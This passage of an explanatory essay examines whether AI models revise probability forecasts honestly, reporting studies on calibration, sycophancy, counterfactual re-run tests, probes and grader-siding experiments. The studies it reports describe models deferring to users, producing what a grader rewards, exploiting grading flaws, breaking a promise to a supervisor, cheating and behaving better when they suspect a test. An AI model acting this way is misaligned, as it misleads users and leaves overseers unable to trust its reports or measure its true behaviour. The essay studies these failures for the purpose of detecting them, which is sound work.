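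Prasad and Nguyen called this last result a logical impossibility, which is a slight overstatement. Two honest debaters with different information can each believe they are 75% likely to win, and each model gave its estimate before seeing the other's latest speech. But only half of all debaters can win, so an average estimate of 83.3% is badly overconfident. The steady rise is a separate failure because it violates the martingale property.

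The models' average stated confidence still rose, from 50% to 57.1%, when they debated copies of themselves and the researchers told them their chance of winning was exactly 50%. These models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may do better. One possible remedy, described in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), is to train models to state calibrated confidence during a debate and to take the other side's confidence into account.

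### Coherent updating and accurate forecasts

A model can respond usefully to evidence without following Bayes' rule closely. In *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), twelve models forecast the same events on several dates and could look up news each time. All twelve became more accurate, and their average Brier score improved from 0.670 to 0.606. Without research tools, the average score stayed near 0.769. Scores improved about ten times more between one date and the next when the models had recorded the most new evidence than when they had recorded the least.

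Making a model more coherent can make its forecasts worse. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a system in which a model revises a running probability and a summary of the evidence after every search. Replacing the model's own revisions with an explicit Bayesian calculation made the forecasts less accurate. The calculation relied on the model's estimates of how likely the evidence was under each outcome, and Bayes' rule can't correct errors in those estimates.

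A model that always answers 50% passes the excess-movement test, but its forecasts are useless. The Martingale Score, the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient and excess movement all compare a model's probabilities with each other, so they measure how coherently it updates. They don't show whether its forecasts are accurate or whether an incoherent revision is dishonest.

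## Checking whether an AI model's revisions are honest

When a model lowers its forecast after a user complains, it may have given the complaint too much weight, or it may have told the user what he wanted to hear. A person would be biased in the first case and strategic in the second, depending on what she believed when she gave the new number. Applying this distinction to a language model therefore requires some idea of what the model believes apart from what it writes.

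### What insincerity would mean for a model

*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) treats a model's stated probabilities as "behavioral commitments" and doesn't assume that any internal state lies behind them. On this view, a model can't privately believe 78% while saying 55%. But it can still mislead people by giving them different probabilities for the same event, whatever its internal state.

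Other researchers look in the network's activity for an internal estimate, which may or may not match the number the model states. If a model has such an estimate, it can be insincere in much the same way as Bob. He et al. studied only expressed beliefs because they considered measuring internal ones an unsolved problem.

One can also define a belief by its effect on behavior. If a model forecasts a 55% chance of recession but drafts a budget that makes sense only at 78%, it seems fair to say that it believes the chance is close to 78%. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) use "belief" in roughly this way in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They change what a model has learned about whoever judges it, then see whether its behavior changes.

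On any of these views, a stated probability shouldn't depend on who will read it, unless the reader's identity is evidence about the event. A probability that changes with the audience is therefore suspect, and it is insincere in the full sense if the model's other behavior still fits the original one.

Unlike Bob, who weighs what he stands to gain each time he publishes, a model can shade its forecasts without considering any reward. Developers adjust a model during training so that highly rated answers become more likely. The resulting habits persist after the ratings stop, so the model's forecasts can still lean toward whatever used to earn good ratings.

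### What training rewards

People tend to give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) cites earlier studies that found the same preference in models trained to predict human ratings. Training can therefore reward a model for agreeing with a user who is wrong. Researchers call the resulting deference sycophancy.

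Models also learn from automatic graders, and may learn to produce what the grader rewards instead of what the user asked for. Højmark and colleagues asked a partly trained model for a random odd number, but the prompt also contained a stray note about a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should produce an even number and answered 4.

Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that forecasting benchmarks can reward boldness. They imagined a model that forecasts US politics from 2023, when the next presidential election is an even bet. The model could pick a winner and make all its other forecasts as if that candidate were certain to win.

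Suppose two parties are equally likely to win an election, and a benchmark has many questions that are 90% likely to resolve "yes" if the first party wins and 10% likely if the second does. An honest model forecasts 50% every time and gets a Brier score of 0.25. A model that assumes the first party will win forecasts 90% every time, and scores about 0.09 if that party wins and 0.73 if it loses. Its average of 0.41 is much worse, but it has an even chance of beating every honest model. This can happen without any strategy on the model's part. If a developer tests many versions and keeps the one with the best score, that version may well be one that happened to assume the right party would win.

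### Running the same forecaster twice

The best evidence of motive among economists came from comparing people with different incentives, such as Federal Reserve staff and private forecasters, but these groups also differ in what they know. A researcher can't return Bob to what he knew in February and ask for his forecast in private, but can come close to doing this with a model. If the model has no other memory, the saved conversation holds everything it has learned since training. The researcher can run the same version again from that point with one sentence changed.

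A test would go like this:

1. Give the model a fixed set of documents about each question, with no access to the web, and ask for a probability.
2. Save the conversation and continue it in several copies. Change only one thing between copies, such as who makes an objection, who will see the reply or what the model learns about how its answer will affect its score.
3. Run each copy many times. If single answers typically vary by 10 points, a 23-point gap between two of them could be chance. With 20 answers from each copy, the margin of error on the gap falls to about 6 points.
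4. Measure every revision from the same starting forecast and compare the copies.
5. Include a copy in which someone supplies real evidence. Without it, a model that never changes its mind would get a perfect result.
6. Compare the stated probability with another sign of what the model believes.

For the last step, the researcher could adapt the tickets that Chambers and Lambert proposed for people. The model chooses between 6.5 points for certain and a ticket worth 10 points if there is a recession. If it believes the chance of a recession is 55%, the ticket is worth 5.5 points on average, so it should take the certain points. At 78%, the ticket is worth 7.8 points and the model should choose it. A model that reports a 55% chance but takes the ticket has contradicted itself, provided it is trying to earn points.

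### An example with invented numbers

In this example with made-up numbers, a model reads some economic reports and says that a recession is 80% likely. The user replies that this is far too high and suggests about 20%, but gives no reason, and the model drops to 55%. In another copy of the conversation, the user attributes the same words to an unnamed commenter, without agreeing or disagreeing, and the model drops only to 78%.

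After the user's bare objection, the model lowered its odds of a recession from 4 to 1 to 11 to 9. It therefore treated the objection as about 3.3 times as likely without a recession as with one. That is slightly stronger evidence than the jobs report that moved Bob's belief from 75% to 50%. For the commenter's objection, the ratio was only 1.13.

The 23-point gap doesn't yet show that the model is insincere, because a user who has read the reports might know more than a passing commenter. So the researcher runs the copies again and tells the model that only an independent grader will see its answer. There are two simple results she might get:

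| Who objects | User sees the answer | Only the grader sees it: model was pleasing the user | Only the grader sees it: model overrates the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Commenter | 78% | 78% | 78% |
| User | 55% | 78% | 55% |

The user's objection is equally good evidence whether or not he sees the reply. If the forecast returns to 78% when he won't see it, the model was adjusting its number to its reader. If it stays at 55%, the model looks more like a biased forecaster than a strategic one.

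A model might be right to lower its forecast from 80% to 55% when a user objects without giving a reason. To find out, the researcher can collect 200 questions on which the model started at 80% and a user objected this way. If about 78% of the events happen, such objections contain almost no information. If 55% happen, the users knew something, and the drop to 55% was correct.

### How far a user's opinion moves a model

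Atwell and colleagues compared how six models respond to a user's opinion and to a third party's. They asked the models how a conversation would end, whether an action was moral and whether a culture would accept it. Each model gave a probability first with no opinion in the prompt, then with an opinion from a person identified only by a common first name, and then with the same opinion from the user.

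They reported average changes in log odds. For a model that starts at 50%, those averages would produce these forecasts:

| Model | A third party predicts the outcome | The user predicts the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 49% | 76% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 48% | 63% |
| Mistral 7B | 57% | 65% |
| Phi-4 14B | 55% | 57% |
| GPT-4o mini | 58% | 60% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52% | 54% |

Opinions from the user had a statistically clear extra effect in every model, but in the last three the extra effect was only 2 or 3 points. Most of the movement in GPT-4o mini would have happened whoever gave the opinion, so a researcher who had tested only opinions from the user would have greatly overstated the model's sycophancy.

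Deference could also make a model look more rational. When a model had underreacted to the evidence, the user's opinion often moved it closer to what Bayes' rule required given its own probabilities. A model that defers to the user can therefore score better on measures of coherent updating than one that doesn't.

Shapira and colleagues tested four newer models, two from Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5) and two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 (Luna and Terra). They took multiple-choice questions that the models had answered correctly, added a sentence supporting a plausible wrong answer, and varied its source. The models followed the user more often than they followed a friend or stranger with no credentials, as in the invented example. But they followed experts, textbooks and lookup tools far more often than they followed the user. When the user backed one wrong answer and a more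 credible source backed another, models that changed their answer usually chose the source's.

The models also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better track record. This looks more like crude weighing of evidence than flattery. The multiple-choice format hides part of the effect, though, because a model whose confidence in an answer falls from 80% to 55% still gives that answer.

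Models vary widely in how much they defer. Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, scored 18 models on 246 propositions. On one version of their measure, where higher scores mean more deference, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 12, GPT-5.4 scored 32 and Grok 4.1 Fast scored 84.

A low score for adopting users' suggestions can simply mean that a model is stubborn. In Shapira and colleagues' comparison, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. But when the suggestion came from a credible source, including cases where it would have corrected a mistake, Opus adopted it only 27% of the time and Sonnet 98%. Instructing the models to resist users also made them less likely to accept good corrections.

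### Does the audience matter?

Shapira and colleagues also ran the private version. They told some copies of each model that the user would see the answer and might respond, and told other copies that only an independent grader would see it. The user's false claim shifted the models' answers by about the same amount either way, as in the last column of the invented table.

The models had noticed the instruction. They answered questions about who would see the reply, and they used that information when it affected their points, in a test where the researchers let them choose between a fixed number of points and a larger number that they would receive only if the user saw the answer.

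This is good evidence that these models were not adjusting their answers to please the reader, at least on factual questions. But training on human approval could still have biased them. A model that learned to agree with users may keep doing so even when no user is present, just as Christiano expected many people in Bob's position to end up believing their convenient numbers. The sycophantic model would then be honest but biased.

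Both groups were also told that only factual correctness would count toward their scores. This makes the groups easier to compare, but it removes one reason a model might have to please a user. A harder test would use stated probabilities and make the user's approval matter in one copy.

### Looking for the belief inside

An internal measure of belief might separate bias from insincerity more directly. One such measure is a probe, a small statistical model trained to estimate some property from a network's internal activity. In the invented example, the model's stated forecast is 78% when the commenter objects and 55% when the user does. If a probe gave 74% and 72% in those two cases, the model would look insincere, because its internal estimate would barely depend on who objected. If the probe instead fell to 50% when the user objected, along with the stated forecast, the model would look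 biased.

The check has to compare how much two measures of the model's confidence change when the user objects. Different measures disagree even when there is nobody to please, so a gap between 78% on one and 74% on the other means little. A gap that appears only when the user objects is suspicious.

It is hard to confirm that the probe measures what the model believes. To check, a researcher needs cases in which she already knows the model's belief, and her main evidence is usually the model's own statements. If she trains the probe on the model's ordinary answers, it might learn to predict the model's next statement, and it would then match an insincere forecast. Token probabilities have a similar weakness, because they describe the text the model is about to write.

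In two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, Shapira and colleagues found 1,000 weights, out of billions, that seemed to support giving in to users, and set them to zero. The models became much less sycophantic, while their reading, factual knowledge and coding hardly changed. But they also became less responsive to experts and reference works, even when these were right. Results from probes and steering vectors, a related technique, carried over less reliably to new kinds of pressure.

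When the researchers repeated the search using claims from reliable sources instead of users, it found about a third of the original weights. Repeating it with new examples of user pressure found 70% to 85% of them. Deference to users therefore relies on some of the same weights as ordinary learning from a prompt, which supports the view that much of it is misjudged updating. Because the overlap was only partial, some of the deference could still be specific to users.

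### Rewarding accurate probabilities

Developers could try to remove the motive by training a model with a proper scoring rule, for example by basing its reward on its Brier score once each question resolves.

This works only if no other part of training rewards a different number. Let *b* be the model's best estimate, *u* the number the user wants to hear and *κ* the weight of the user's approval relative to accuracy. Suppose that training as a whole favors the report *r* that maximizes

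$$-(r-b)^2-\kappa\,(r-u)^2$$

The best report is

$$r=\frac{b+\kappa u}{1+\kappa}$$

which has the same form as Bob's compromise between his belief and his last forecast. In the invented example, *b* is 78% and *u* is 20%, so the model would say 55% if approval counted about two thirds as much as accuracy. Even if it counted only one twentieth as much, the model would say 75%. Adding a proper score to a training process that still rewards approval therefore reduces the distortion without removing it.

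Scoring forecasts by outcomes has a clear advantage over telling a model to resist users. If the training questions include unsupported objections, the score rewards the model for moving exactly as much as those objections deserve, so the model doesn't need to be stubborn in general. But you can't tell from the score how the model reached its forecast. Paleka and colleagues warned that models may have seen human forecasts of the same events, and a model that copies a good forecast gets the same reward as one that works out the same forecast itself.

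Atwell and colleagues instead trained Llama 3.2 1B for coherence, which requires no outcomes. They picked the answers that best fitted Bayes' rule, given the model's other stated probabilities, and trained it to give those answers whether or not a user had offered an opinion. The extra effect of the user's opinion fell by about 90%.

That apparent gain in honesty came mostly from the model deferring to third parties as well as the user. Starting from 50%, the average changes would have taken the original model to 49% for a third party and 76% for the user. After training, they would have taken it to 66% and 68%, nearly closing the gap. When the researchers averaged five answers to each question, the trained model moved further toward the user than the original had.

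A developer could easily get the same result by training directly against the gap. A good score would then be little evidence of what the test was meant to measure, as with the tests that ignorant experts can pass. Keeping some comparisons out of training would help, particularly those with real evidence and with no opinion at all.

### Models that side with their grader

Højmark and colleagues thought that experiments relying on claims in a prompt would be unreliable, because a model may not believe a claim such as "only a grader will see this". They therefore changed what the model had learned by training it further on invented news articles, textbooks and academic papers.

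They made two copies of the same model. One copy's documents implied that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way to write a loop in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. The other copy's documents implied the reverse. Both copies then did the same coding tasks. If the first used list comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 40%, the "grader gap" would be 30 percentage points.

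Graders and users must have opposing preferences, so that the model has to choose which to satisfy. If a model learned only that graders like list comprehensions and then used more of them, it might have inferred that users like them too, or the documents might just have primed it to use the technique.

The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one training run, which was meant to improve its capabilities and included no safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more often, whether against users or against OpenAI's leadership. When the documents set users against leadership, the gap stayed near zero, so the training had increased the influence of graders in particular.

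The same thing happened in a task that tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, then found that it couldn't finish without it. Whether the late version kept its promise depended heavily on whether its documents had implied that graders reward honesty or finishing the task. The documents affected the early version much less.

The researchers checked the measure on models whose motives they could partly control. A version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to exploit flaws in its grading had a gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. Other versions were trained to flatter users, graders or OpenAI's leadership, and on short Python tasks each showed its largest gap for the group it was trained to flatter. Internal measures of belief need the same kind of check. Researchers could train a model to state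 numbers other than its best estimates, then test whether a probe finds those best estimates.

The study's method would also suit stated probabilities, which the study didn't measure. Researchers could teach one copy of a model that graders reward bold forecasts while users want cautious ones, and teach a second copy the reverse. If the model forecasts honestly, both copies would state the same probability when given the same evidence.

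The results give another reason to be careful about training against a test. A model disposed to be honest and a model disposed to satisfy its grader behave identically as long as the grader rewards honesty. Højmark and colleagues warned that punishing bad behavior may teach the second model only that this grader penalizes it.

### Models that suspect a test

If a model recognizes the experiment and behaves especially well in it, every copy may state the same probability, and the researcher will wrongly conclude that the audience makes no difference. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article from the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技, reports that in 96% of runs of a pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. The figure comes from the UK AI Security Institute, which published its findings in December in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

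*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) distinguishes noticing a test from behaving differently because of it. A model could notice every test and still give the same forecasts it would give anywhere else. Anthropic had reported signs of test awareness connected to a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for the same model, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objected that the company said almost nothing about how much the awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction.

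A researcher can estimate how much a model's suspicion of being tested affects its revisions by varying that suspicion. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of their behavior. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated 57% of the time without the line and 53% with it. For Claude Fable 5.2, the rate fell from 34% to 7%. peralice called these results, from a couple of days' work, very tentative, and they concern cheating, not confidence. If the newer model's forecasts were equally sensitive, a researcher who tested it only with the line included would miss about four fifths of the dishonest ones.

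Removing the label doesn't guarantee that a model will believe the task is real work, so the true difference could be larger. A model can also honestly change its forecast when it knows it is being tested, because that knowledge can be evidence about the answer. Paleka and colleagues gave the example of asking in 2025 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so a model that knows its examiner already has the answer can rule out "yes". Because being asked about a past event can justify a large revision, a test of honesty should use events that haven't happened yet, even though the researcher will then have to wait for the outcomes.
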